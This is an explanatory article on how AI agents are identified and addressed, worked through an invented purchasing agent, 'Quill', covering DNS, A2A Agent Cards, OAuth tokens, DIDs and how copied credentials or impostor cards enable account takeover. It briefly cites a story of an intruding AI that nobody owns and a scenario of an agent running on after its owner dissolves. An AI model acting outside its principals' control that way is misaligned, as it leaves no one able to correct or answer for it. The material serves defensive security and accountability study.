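# How AI agents are addressed, and how their accounts can be taken over

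## What makes an AI agent addressable

An AI agent is a running system that uses an AI model, instructions, memory and tools to act over several steps, either for someone else or on its own behalf. Agents place orders, answer customers, write and run code, and exchange messages with other agents. The people and firms that deal with an agent need it to be addressable, meaning that it has a stable point through which others can identify it, communicate with it and apply consequences to it. A human being has a body, a name and a passport number, but an agent has entries in other people's systems, such as an account number or a web address. Whoever controls those entries can make promises and spend money in the agent's name. Account usurpation, which security writers usually call account takeover, happens when someone gains that control without authority.

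Take an invented purchasing agent called Quill, which an invented firm, Orchard, runs to buy glass jars and packaging. Outsiders know Quill by four strings:

- the display name "Quill";
- account 48213 on an online marketplace;
- the endpoint `https://agents.orchard.example/quill`, where its messages arrive;
- `did:web:orchard.example:quill`, a decentralised identifier (DID), which is an identifier in a format of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that resolves to a document listing its keys and, optionally, its endpoints.

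A supplier receives an order for 40,000 jars in Quill's name, but Orchard's managers say they didn't want any. The supplier wants to query the order, find out who placed it and recover the cost from someone. How much the four strings help depends on what each one leads to.

### What "Quill" can refer to

The supplier blames Quill, but that word covers at least six things, and each can change while the others stay as they were.

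| Part | In Quill's case | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers inside a language model that Orchard licenses from an outside developer and that other customers use too | The developer releases a new version |
| Configuration | The system prompt (standing text that goes before every request to the model), the list of tools and the code that connects them | An Orchard engineer edits the prompt |
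| Running instance | The process now executing on a rented server | A restart ends one process and begins another |
| Memory | Stored records of past orders, prices and conversations | Each new order adds to it |
| Account | Entry 48213 in the marketplace's database | The marketplace suspends it |
| Principal | Orchard, the firm for which Quill acts | Orchard sells its purchasing business, Quill included |

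Researchers group these parts in different ways. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, divides an agent into the language model's weights and a fixed "scaffold" or "harness", which includes the system prompt and the code that routes tool calls and extracts an answer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as the model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding. It uses "agent instance" for the version a particular user has, with its own interaction history and tools, and compares this to a numbered process in an operating system. Two instances of the same agent may serve different users and behave differently, so a fault in one may not justify acting against the other. An instance also does not correspond to a machine, since one piece of hardware can process requests from several instances in a single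 batch.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) has a separate category for the workload, which is one specific execution on one host under one cloud account. The same configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. Thirty copies of Quill's process might share one memory and one account, and the supplier would still say that Quill had sent the order. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent that should be held accountable for its acts as the interaction history, data, tools and connecting code, and treats the model as infrastructure.

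Which of these groupings should be called an "agent" is a separate dispute. The supplier's simpler and more immediate problem is that none of Quill's four strings directly identifies the weights, the memory or the process. The number 48213 identifies an account, and something else has to connect that account to a piece of software, a key or an owner. That connection, together with the evidence for it, is called a binding.

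### Identifiers, credentials and keys

An identifier is a string that picks out one entry in a particular system. In another system, the same string may pick out nothing or something else. Quill's account number, 48213, could be a delivery van in a haulier's records. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in a formal model of agent identity by attaching every identity claim to a "domain", such as one trading platform, within which the claim has meaning. An endpoint is the network location where others send messages for an agent. Quill's endpoint is also an identifier, because it picks out one location on the web. Quill's account number is not an endpoint, because others can send messages to it only through the marketplace.

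The controller of an identifier is whoever can change what it points to or which keys are valid for it. Quill's endpoint and DID both depend on the domain name orchard.example, so whoever administers that domain controls both. Orchard's staff and the marketplace's staff both control Quill's account, since Orchard's staff can change its password and the marketplace's staff can suspend it or give it to someone else. An identifier's controller may not be the agent's principal. If Orchard pays a contractor to manage its domain, the contractor can redirect Quill's messages even though Quill has never acted for the contractor.

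To act under an identifier, a party presents a credential, such as a password, a private key or a token. A service issues a token after a login and accepts it for a limited time or a limited set of actions. Authentication is the check that the credential is valid for the identifier, and authorisation is the decision about what the party presenting it may do. For example, the marketplace can confirm that a request carries a valid token for 48213 and still refuse to ship 40,000 jars on credit.

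Engineers have made much more progress on authentication. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, drafts, regulations and guidelines that bear on agent identity. They judged only one entry ready for production, the related schemes WIMSE and SPIFFE, which give each running process a short-lived certificate. These schemes don't cover authorisation. The certificate is good evidence that a trusted process is connecting, but it doesn't show what the process will do next.

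Public-key cryptography lets a party authenticate without handing over its secret. Orchard generates two linked numbers, a private key, which it stores where only Quill's software should be able to use it, and a public key, which it publishes. To sign an order *m*, the software computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The marketplace then runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" if the matching private key produced *s* and nobody has altered *m* since. Working out the private key from the public one would take more computing power than anyone has. An eavesdropper could copy a signed order and send it again later with the signature still valid, so services include an order number or ask the signer to sign a random number they have just generated. A valid signature shows only that someone used the private key, although Ramil and colleagues describe signatures of this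 kind as proof that an entity owns its identity. Verify returns the same result whether Quill's software, an Orchard employee, or a thief with a copy of the key signed the order.

### Ships, companies and software

Leibo and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, discuss addressability as part of a larger argument about personhood. They argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer when doing so solves a practical problem, rather than something societies discover, and that this bundle needs an address. They describe the address as a "stable locus" or "proper name". An entity has one when others can identify it, communicate with it and make it subject to the consequences of its obligations or of how it uses its rights. A reader can accept this account of addresses and reject the account of personhood, since a supplier needs somewhere to send a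 complaint about Quill whatever Quill's moral or legal status.

Their leading example is the arrested ship. A ship can do great damage in a port, but its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies, and suing that owner in person is then likely to be futile. Maritime law therefore allows an action *in rem*, against the thing itself. The authorities arrest the ship, and if the owners do not appear to defend it and satisfy the claim, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. The ship can serve as a defendant because it is present and worth something, and nobody has to believe that it has a mind.

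A company, unlike a ship, has no hull to seize, so the law makes it addressable through an entry in a register, designated agents and a headquarters. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware's certificate of formation for a limited liability company requires only the address of a registered office and the name and address of an agent who accepts court papers for the company. Many American states do not require such companies to disclose their owners. A claimant can therefore find the company, serve it with papers and win a judgment against it without learning who is behind it.

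Leibo and colleagues point out that property needs two addresses, one for the owner and one for the asset, while a person needs only one. If Quill is Orchard's property, the supplier must be able to identify both what sent the order (account 48213, perhaps) and who owns it (Orchard). With a human buyer, the same individual places the order and owes the money.

The two-address arrangement fails when one address stops working. Suppose that Orchard dissolves while Quill keeps running on a server it pays for with its trading income. Quill can still be reached at its endpoint, but no one can be reached at the owner's address. Leibo and colleagues expect such ownerless agents to become common, though they argue from scenarios and do not count cases. They propose letting the law sanction the agent itself. The agent would hold a registered title to operate, which would serve as its legal address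 and which a court could revoke. According to the summary of their work in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two routes to accountability. One is to tie each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other is to grant the agent legal personhood along with assets from which a court can satisfy a judgment.

Arresting a ship works because there is one hull, it is valuable, and it cannot be in two ports at once. The comparison is weaker for Quill because anyone with access to its files can copy them in minutes. Leibo and colleagues concede that an agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain new credentials. In Quill's case, a court could usefully arrest something that stays put and costs money to replace, such as a deposit, a bank balance or a permission to trade. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent for the deposit in Roman law. A slave owner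 could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, with which a slave did business, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance backing an agent's trades.

### Reaching, attributing and sanctioning

An address can help others reach an agent, attribute acts to it or sanction it. The same address may work for one of these uses and be useless for another.

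The supplier can reach Quill by writing to its endpoint, and may have an answer within seconds. The answer shows that some system responds at that location today, but not that the same system placed the order or has any power to cancel it. Lower-level network addresses have the same weakness. *Upgrade or Switch* (2025) considers giving every agent its own IPv6 address, one of 2^128 possible numbers, so that anyone could contact it directly. But privacy features in phones and cloud systems replace part of such an address every few hours or days, and the address doesn't prove who owns the agent or that its code is intact. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may run across several devices, migrate to the cloud and act for different principals under different authority, so a network operator can't tell from a data packet's source and destination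 which agent is acting or on whose behalf.

Attributing an act means connecting it to whoever did it or must answer for it. An account is more useful for this than an endpoint. The marketplace's log records that the order for the jars came from a session logged in as 48213, and Chan and colleagues note that actions on a service with a login are attributed by default to the account holder. They add that some services identify that user only by a pseudonym. Connecting the pseudonym to a legal entity requires what they call identity binding, in which someone authenticates an identity, say by checking Orchard's company registration, and then links it to the agent or its actions. They compare the result to a licence plate, which can be traced through a registry to a driver. A trusted intermediary can keep the link private and release it when a legal claim requires it.

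An act can be traced to Orchard without being traced to Quill. Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which ties an AI's act to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent apart from another. If a buyer in Orchard's office uses the same login as Quill, account 48213 provides only thin identity. Shared credentials appear to be common. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite but did not collect, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (secret strings that a program sends with each request), and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

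A name inside a message does not prove who sent it. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story in which investigators trace an intrusion to an AI that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody will admit the AI is theirs. An order signed "Quill" is equally weak evidence, because any program can write that word. A signature that verifies against the keys in Quill's DID document would be far better evidence, although, as already described, it would not show who used the key.

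Finally, the supplier wants someone to bear the cost. The marketplace can suspend account 48213 or keep a deposit without knowing which piece of software misbehaved. Whether that is enough depends on whose behavior the sanction is meant to change. Arbel and colleagues, who want the law to give agents themselves an incentive to behave, use the example of twins, Anna and Betty. Anna is blamed whenever either of them does wrong, and Betty, who does not care about Anna, carries on as before. By that reasoning, if Quill shares its account with a second Orchard agent that handles returns, a suspension triggered by the returns agent also affects Quill and may deter neither. The argument assumes that agents have goals and change their behavior in response to penalties. A marketplace that only wants Orchard's managers to tighten their controls does not need that assumption, because losing the account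 hurts Orchard whichever agent was at fault.

Quill's DID is a poor target for penalties by comparison. It may be the best of the four strings for attribution, and it can lead a message to Quill if its document lists an endpoint. But the threat model that Ramil and colleagues adopt assumes that an adversary can register valid DIDs at negligible cost, so losing one hardly matters. Orchard's registered office leads to a firm that a court can enforce a judgment against, but a letter delivered there this afternoon will not stop Quill's process from ordering another 40,000 jars tonight. To stop those orders, somebody at the marketplace has to suspend 48213, or somebody at Orchard has to revoke the credential.

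## Names, endpoints and account logins

The supplier will probably send Quill a question about the jars before anyone suspends account 48213. To do so, the supplier's software has to turn the name "Quill" into a place on a network and find a way there. In *A note on Inter-Network Naming, Addressing, and Routing*, Shoch (1978) wrote that a name indicates what someone is looking for, an address indicates where it is, and a route is the way to get there.

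Shoch's main illustration is the telephone system. A caller looks up "Stanford University" in the phone book and finds a number, and the exchanges pick a route each time the caller dials. One name may lead to several numbers, and several names may lead to the same one. If the call fails, the caller can redial to get another route, then try another number, then look under another name. Shoch also notes that a call meant for a person always goes to a telephone. Anyone near it can answer, and messages to agents have the same weakness.

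Saltzer's *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations* (1993, first published in 1982) lists four kinds of thing that a network can name: services, the computers (nodes) that run them, the points where computers attach to the network, and the paths between those points. Reaching a service requires binding the service to a node, the node to an attachment point, and the attachment point to a path. Each object's address is the name of the object it is bound to. A service can move to another computer "without losing its identity" as long as its name stays the same and somebody updates the binding.

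Saltzer warned against inferring too much from a table of bindings. If a table shows that the DIALOG service runs on node 5, an administrator can edit it to show node 6. But editing the table isn't enough to rename DIALOG, because the old name also appears in users' programs, documentation, scribbled notes and advertisements. Similarly, Orchard can quickly move Quill to a new server, but to change Quill's endpoint, it would have to find every supplier who has saved the old one.

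### One message to Quill

Suppose the supplier knows only the name "Quill" and finds it in a trade directory. The table shows where the question about the jars goes from there.

| Step | What happens | Who controls the binding | What the supplier has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The supplier looks up "Quill" and finds `https://agents.orchard.example/quill` | The directory's operator and whoever can edit the entry | Which endpoint the directory lists under that name |
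| DNS lookup | Software translates `agents.orchard.example` into the number 192.0.2.44 | Orchard's domain administrator, the domain's registrar and the operator of `.example` | Which number the domain's records give at present |
| Route | Networks pass the data along to 192.0.2.44 | The network operators on the way | That a machine replies from that number |
| Encrypted connection | The machine presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key | The certificate authority and whoever holds the key | That the machine holds a key certified for `agents.orchard.example` |
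| Description file | The supplier's software downloads a file about Quill | Whoever can publish files on that host | What the publisher claims about Quill |
| Message | The software sends the question to the endpoint in the file | Orchard's engineers, who choose which program receives it | That some program accepted the question and answered |

The Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory spread over many organisations' servers. A lookup starts at a root server, which refers the supplier's software to the servers for `.example`. Those refer it to Orchard's own name servers, which return 192.0.2.44. The software may keep that answer for minutes or hours, so some messages still go to the old machine after the endpoint moves to a new one. Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, but an extension called DNSSEC adds a signature showing that the answer matches what the domain's administrator published.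 The registrar, the firm through which Orchard registered the domain, can change which name servers are listed for it. An employee with the password to Orchard's registrar account can therefore control Quill's endpoint without access to Quill's server.

A network address identifies a machine, which may run dozens of programs. An early Internet memo, *Name, addresses, ports, and routes*, describes the 16-bit port number that selects one of those programs. Encrypted web traffic normally goes to port 443.

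To set up the encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular domain, here `agents.orchard.example`. The server then signs data from the current connection with the matching private key. Before issuing the most common kind of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to place a particular file there. It doesn't look Orchard up in a company register. Many firms also leave the private key with a hosting company, whose machines decrypt each message before passing it on. In that case, the padlock icon the supplier sees is evidence of a secure connection to the hosting company's machine. Usually only the server presents a certificate, so this check doesn't establish anything about the supplier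 for Quill's server.

The answer comes from whatever program Orchard's engineers have connected to `/quill`. If thirty copies of Quill are running, the supplier's next question may go to a different copy. If Orchard has replaced Quill with a new product and kept the endpoint, the supplier will see no difference in any of the six steps.

### Agent Cards

The description file has a standard form in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of rules for messages between agents from different vendors. The file, called an Agent Card, sits at a fixed path on the agent's host, so software that knows the host can find the card without a directory. An abridged card for Quill might read:

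```json
{
  "name": "Quill",
  "description": "Buys glass jars and packaging",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.orchard.example/quill",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote",
    "name": "Request a quote",
    "description": "Asks suppliers for prices",
    "tags": ["purchasing"]
  }]
}
```

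According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a complete card must also list the agent's capabilities and the formats it accepts and returns. The provider, security schemes and signatures are optional, so a valid card can leave out the organisation behind the agent, which is what the supplier most wants to know.

The optional signature works like the signed order described earlier, with one extra step. The signer first puts the card into a standard form, with sorted fields and no stray spaces, because a signature over one file would fail on another that had the same information in a different order or with different spacing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, the signature carries a key identifier, `kid`, and a web address, `jku`, from which the client fetches the public keys. The client then checks the signature against the standard form.

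The client must also decide whose keys to accept. An impostor can write a card for "Quill", sign it with their own key and point `jku` to their own server, and the signature will verify. A signature helps only a client that already knows which signers or key addresses it trusts, which is why *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, describes a signed card as evidence that the card is unaltered and came from a "recognized signer". Orchard's signature would show that Orchard stood behind the card's description, but not that the program at the endpoint currently fits it.

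A2A has changed quickly. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, two months later. IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that version 0.3, of July 2025, moved the card from `agent.json` to `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so a client built from an older guide looks in the wrong place. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026 and added signed cards.

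A month later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, integration into Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, and production use in several industries. These figures come from the protocol's host, and an organisation can support the standard without publishing any signed cards. Otsuka and colleagues, in their comparison of standards, rated A2A a partial solution for agent identity because its signatures protect the card's integrity but it leaves authorisation to other protocols.

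### Registries for tools and agents

A client can use a fixed path only if it already knows the host. A registry lists entries by name, so a client can look one up without knowing the host.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Its maintainers opened a preview of an official server registry in September 2025 and froze version 0.1 of the registry's programming interface the following month. Publishers list servers under reversed domain names. To publish `example.orchard/prices`, Orchard would have to prove that it controls orchard.example, for instance by adding a record to the domain's DNS. A publisher without a domain can use a name that starts with `io.github` and prove control by logging in to the code-hosting site GitHub. The registry stores a description of the server and a pointer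 to its software, which stays in a package repository or on the publisher's server.

An entry like this identifies a tool that Quill might use, and Quill itself needn't be in the registry. The name shows only who could publish under orchard.example on the day of publication. It doesn't show whether the price-lookup code does what Orchard says it does, so a client has to inspect the code or trust Orchard.

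The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed directory of AI agents. A group of security engineers proposed it in 2025 and submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply endorsement. Later that year, the domain registrar GoDaddy began building a public registry based on the idea. In the original design, an agent's name includes its protocol, identifier, capability, provider and version. A registration authority checks the applicant, and a certificate authority issues a certificate. A client that looks up the name receives a signed record containing the agent's endpoint.

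A signed record makes it harder for someone between the client and the registry to substitute another endpoint. It also adds to the parties that can affect where "Quill" leads, which include the registration authority, the certificate authority and the registry's operator. The version is part of the name, so upgrading Quill from 2.3 to 2.4 changes its name, and a supplier that saved the old name would have to learn the new one.

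### Signed web requests

Quill also visits suppliers' websites to compare prices, and the website then has to identify its visitor. Websites have traditionally relied on the visitor's network address and the `User-Agent` line, where a browser or program describes itself, but any program can write anything in that line.

In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to websites. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a fixed path on its own domain. Each request carries the signature, a pointer to that domain and an expiry time. The signature covers at least the name of the website being visited, so a request signed for one site fails at another. The website fetches the operator's public keys and checks the signature against them. A valid signature shows that the visitor could use the private key matching a public key that the domain's owner had published.

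The signing method has been an IETF standard since 2024, but the rules for agents were still drafts when an IETF working group took them up in 2025. That year Cloudflare, a network company that filters traffic for many websites, began verifying these signatures, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests. Because many customers' agents send requests under OpenAI's keys, a website can tell from the signature that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer sent the agent. If Quill browsed through such a service, the glass supplier would see the service's name in its log, not Orchard's.

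### A name that survives a move

Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, proposed in January 2026 that agents should have identifiers of their own kind, which don't depend on where they run. He begins with an invoice-approval agent at a web address. The company changes cloud provider, the address changes, and every workflow that used the old one breaks. Audit logs become ambiguous too, since a reader can't tell whether the old and new addresses belonged to the same agent. Rodriguez derives five requirements:

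- The identifier must stay the same when the agent moves between hosts, cloud providers or regions.
- Others must be able to search for agents by what they can do.
- Finding an agent must not depend on a single registry.
- An organisation must be able to limit a search to its own agents or extend it to others.
- An agent that claims a capability must be able to present proof signed by an authority that the other party trusts.

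His scheme would give Quill an identifier such as `agent://orchard.example/purchasing/packaging/llm_01h4…`. The domain name is the "trust root", which names the organisation that vouches for the agent. The middle part describes what the agent does, and the last part is a unique number with a prefix for the type of agent.

To find Quill, a client computes a hash, a fixed-length number, from the trust root and the path. It then looks up the hash in a distributed hash table, a directory that many computers hold jointly. The record there contains Quill's full identifier, its current endpoints, an expiry date and a token that Orchard has signed. The client checks the token with public keys that Orchard publishes on its website. When Quill moves, Orchard changes the endpoints but not the identifier. Quill also registers under each shorter path, so a search for `/purchasing` finds it along with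 Orchard's other buyers.

The opening example supports Rodriguez's argument less than it seems to, because Orchard can already change hosts without changing Quill's web address, by editing the DNS record for `agents.orchard.example`. In Saltzer's terms, that web address is itself a name, and Orchard can update its binding. The argument is stronger for an agent at an address that belongs to its host, such as the invented `quill.cloudhost.example`, because that agent would need a new address if it changed hosts.

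The new identifier also depends on Orchard keeping its domain, since a different trust root makes a different identifier. Rodriguez wants a change of path to have the same effect, so moving Quill from `/purchasing/packaging` to `/purchasing/glass` would create a new agent under the scheme, even if the software stayed the same. His rule is that two identifiers denote the same agent if and only if they match byte for byte after capital letters and similar details are standardized. Orchard could replace Quill's language model and keep the same identifier, so the scheme would still count it as the same agent.

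Rodriguez found that the path format could describe all 369 tools he took from five agent frameworks, and that searches returned the right agents in a simulation with generated data and 10,000 registrations. He reports that a move preserves identity "by construction", which means this follows from the design and is not an experimental result. The tests don't show whether companies would run the shared directory, and he invites suggestions on how to give them a reason to.

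### Account names and account numbers

Logins work differently from everything above because one organisation, the marketplace, controls the whole system. It creates the account, stores its records and decides which credentials to accept. Its entry for Quill has at least two identifiers, a display name ("Quill") for people and an account number (48213) for software. Orchard's staff can change the display name, and another customer can use the same one unless the marketplace forbids duplicates. A careful service never changes an account number or gives it to anyone else.

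The name "Quill" in a supplier's records may therefore refer to a different account next year. The same can happen with short usernames on services that let one person claim a username another has given up. OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one service through another, requires the issuing service to give each user an identifier that it never reassigns. Websites are supposed to recognise a returning user by that identifier and the issuer's name, not by an email address, which can pass to someone else.

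However, a permanent number doesn't tie the account to one agent. Orchard can connect 48213 to a different agent without telling anyone, and the account keeps its ratings and order history.

### Passwords, API keys and tokens

Passwords suit people who log in by typing, so services usually issue API keys to programs instead. These keys tend to remain valid until someone revokes them, and anyone who has a key can often do everything the account can do.

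OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An Orchard employee logs in on the marketplace's own page and agrees to let Quill read and place orders. The marketplace gives Quill's software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The token might last an hour and cover only those two actions. Often the software also receives a refresh token, which it uses to get the next access token without involving the employee. Orchard can later cancel Quill's access without changing the employee's password.

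Quill then attaches the access token to each order. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means that the service accepts it from whoever presents it. The marketplace's decision comes down to three conditions:

accept(*t*, *action*) = genuine(*t*) ∧ now < expiry(*t*) ∧ *action* ∈ scope(*t*)

In words, the marketplace must have issued token *t*, the token must not have expired, and it must cover the action. None of these conditions depends on who sends the token, so if a copy ends up in a log file and a stranger sends it from another country, all three still hold and the marketplace records an order from 48213. A service can add other checks, such as a list of permitted network addresses, or bind the token to a private key that the sender must also use. Encryption in transit keeps outsiders from reading the token, but it doesn't stop someone from using a copy taken at either end.

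An API key works the same way, usually with a later expiry date or none. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes coding agents that use whatever credentials they find on a developer's computer, including GitHub access tokens, cloud logins and the SSH keys developers use to connect to servers. It calls all of these bearer secrets. The term is not strictly accurate for SSH keys, because software signs with the key and never sends it, but anyone who copies a key stored in an ordinary file can use it just as well.

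When an agent borrows a person's credentials, the service also can't distinguish the agent's acts from the person's, as with a shared login. Ganesan lists this among the recurring failures in agent security. An OAuth extension called token exchange partly fixes it by letting a token name both an actor and a subject, on whose behalf the actor is acting. The log could then show that Quill placed an order on behalf of the head of purchasing, provided that only Quill had the token.

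Most of the tools that agents connect to still use simpler methods. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. He also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, including 2,117 that were valid and could have been used by anyone who read the files.

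### How many organisations share keys

The figures given earlier, that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, come from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing APIs and agents. Otsuka and colleagues took both from its 2026 report on agent security. Gravitee's announcement of the report (2026) cites a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. According to a later release, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the polling company Opinion Matters carried out the survey in December 2025. It covered 500 people in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom, all in senior technology jobs at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees.

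Neither release contains the 45.6% or the 21.9%, so these 750 people may not be the ones who answered those questions. The blog post *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, by The Nexus Guard, a developer of agent-identity software, describes the sample as more than 900 executives and practitioners and credits the numbers to another vendor, AGAT Software. Claw Times, a news site, attributes the 45.6% to Gravitee.

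The two sources also word the figures differently. Otsuka and colleagues write that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent and that the rest use shared keys or human credentials, which treats these as answers to one question. The Nexus Guard reports that 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys when agents authenticate to one another, which looks like a separate question. Orchard could answer yes to both if it gave Quill its own account at the marketplace while its internal agents shared a key. The two percentages are best read as separate answers from people at larger firms, collected by a vendor with a product to sell, and not as shares of all organisations.

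Another survey suggests that long-lived credentials are common. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance report commissioned by the identity-software company Strata, found that 44% of surveyed organisations used or planned to use fixed API keys for their agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. These figures don't separate current use from plans, and a fixed key is not necessarily a shared one. Orchard could issue one permanent key to Quill and another to its returns agent, and the marketplace's log would then show which key was used to order the jars.

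## Decentralised identifiers

If Quill trades on three marketplaces, it needs three accounts, and a supplier on one marketplace can't easily confirm that the accounts on the other two belong to the same agent. A decentralised identifier is meant to solve this. Orchard creates the identifier and publishes its associated keys, and Quill's software can then prove control of the identifier to any marketplace or supplier.

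W3C (2022) announced version 1.0 of the DID specification as an official web standard in July 2022. The current text, *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), became a Candidate Recommendation in March 2026, a stage at which W3C asks developers to test a specification but does not yet endorse it.

A DID does not require a central registry, but it may have one. Sporny and colleagues allow DIDs that build on identifiers from an existing centralised system, so some DIDs are much less decentralised than others.

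### The string and the document

A DID has three parts, separated by colons: `did`, the name of a method, and a string whose format the method defines. In `did:web:orchard.example:quill`, the method is `web`. A method is a set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating one kind of DID. Its specification must cover all four operations, although it may state that changes or deactivation are impossible.

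Looking up a DID produces its DID document. Quill's might read as follows, with the key shortened:

```json
{
  "@context": "https://www.w3.org/ns/did/v1.1",
  "id": "did:web:orchard.example:quill",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:orchard.example:quill#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:orchard.example:quill",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk…"
  }],
  "authentication": ["did:web:orchard.example:quill#key-1"],
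  "service": [{
    "id": "did:web:orchard.example:quill#messages",
    "type": "AgentMessages",
    "serviceEndpoint": "https://agents.orchard.example/quill"
  }]
}
```

A verification method, usually a public key, is a means of checking a proof. The `authentication` list contains the keys that Quill's software may use to log in. Other lists contain keys for purposes such as signing statements (`assertionMethod`) or setting up encryption, and a key is valid only for the purposes it is listed under. If Orchard also wanted Quill to sign orders, it would add a key under `assertionMethod`, preferably a different one from the login key. The `service` entry gives the endpoint where suppliers can send messages.

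Only the `id` field is required in a DID document. A document with no keys and no endpoint is still valid, but nobody can log in under the DID or use it to send a message. No standard field records which language model Quill uses or the registered name of the company that owns Quill.

Orchard could use another optional field, `alsoKnownAs`, to link the DID to Quill's marketplace profile. But anyone can put someone else's profile in that field. *Controlled Identifiers v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and colleagues, 2025), the standard on which the new DID text builds, advises against treating two identifiers as equivalent unless each points to the other. Even then, it recommends checking the link independently. A supplier would therefore want Quill's marketplace profile to show the DID too.

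### Subject and controller

The subject of a DID is whatever the DID identifies, which may be a person, an organisation, an object or an idea. The controller is whoever can change the DID document. Quill is the subject of its DID, and Orchard is supposed to be the controller.

A document can name its controllers in an optional top-level `controller` field. Without that field, as in Quill's document, control depends entirely on where the document is stored. Anyone who can replace the file on Orchard's website is by definition a controller, whether or not Orchard's managers know about it. The `controller` line inside the key's entry is only a claim about who controls that key, and Longley and colleagues warn that the claim may be false.

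Quill's software needs the private key that matches `key-1`, but it doesn't need permission to edit the document. The standard calls a party with only the private key a DID delegate. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a child whose parent controls the child's DID document. The child can log in from a personal device, but can't authorise a second device without the parent. If Orchard likewise withholds permission to edit the document, faulty Quill software can misuse `key-1` but can't add keys or lock Orchard out.

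Because the controller chooses which keys to list, the standard treats a proof made with a listed key as the controller's own, even when someone else holds the private key. If Orchard lists a contractor's key, a supplier's software will accept the contractor's answers as Orchard's. The rule only covers how proofs are checked, so a court could still decide that the contractor should pay for the jars.

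Saucier, who co-chairs a working group on DID methods, argues in *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* that two roles, subject and controller, are too few. Saucier's example is a purchasing agent much like Quill. The agent is the subject and its company is the controller, but a department may operate the agent, and the beneficiary may be a client it buys for. A system that records only that "the user authorized the app" loses these distinctions. In the dispute over the jars, an engineer would want to find the operator, who can explain Quill's instructions, while the supplier's lawyer would care more about the company that has to pay.

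### Looking up Quill's DID

The supplier's software turns a DID into a document through a process called resolution. For Quill, it takes these steps:

1. It reads the method name, `web`, and applies the rules for that method.
2. It turns the rest of the DID into a web address by replacing the colon with a slash and adding a file name, which gives `https://orchard.example/quill/did.json`.
3. It downloads that file, relying on the DNS lookup and the certificate check described earlier.
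4. It checks that the `id` in the file matches the DID it started with.

*Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1*, a companion specification by Sabadello and Zagidulin (2026), sets out the general rules for this process. It is also still a candidate. A resolver returns the document with information about the lookup and about the document itself, such as its version (PPC Land, *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1*, 2026). If the lookup fails, an error code gives the reason. Code 404 means the resolver found no document, 501 that it doesn't support the method, and 410 that the controller has deactivated the DID.

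Many companies will use a resolver that someone else runs. They have to trust its operator to return the real document, because a dishonest operator could substitute one with different keys. The operator can also log which DIDs each client looks up and so learn who is dealing with whom.

### A challenge answered with a signature

Suppose a program contacts the supplier, claims to be Quill and asks to change the delivery address for the jars. The supplier's software sends back a challenge *c*, which contains a new random number, the supplier's name and the time. The program signs it with a private key and returns the signature *s*. The supplier's software then resolves Quill's DID and applies this test:

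accept(*s*) = *key* ∈ authentication(*document*) ∧ Verify(*key*, *c*, *s*) ∧ *c* is fresh

In words, the document must list the key for logging in, the signature must match the key and the challenge, and nobody may have answered the same challenge before. Including the supplier's name in the challenge helps protect against an impostor who poses as the supplier and forwards Quill a challenge from the real one. Quill's software can refuse to sign a challenge that names a party other than the one it is talking to.

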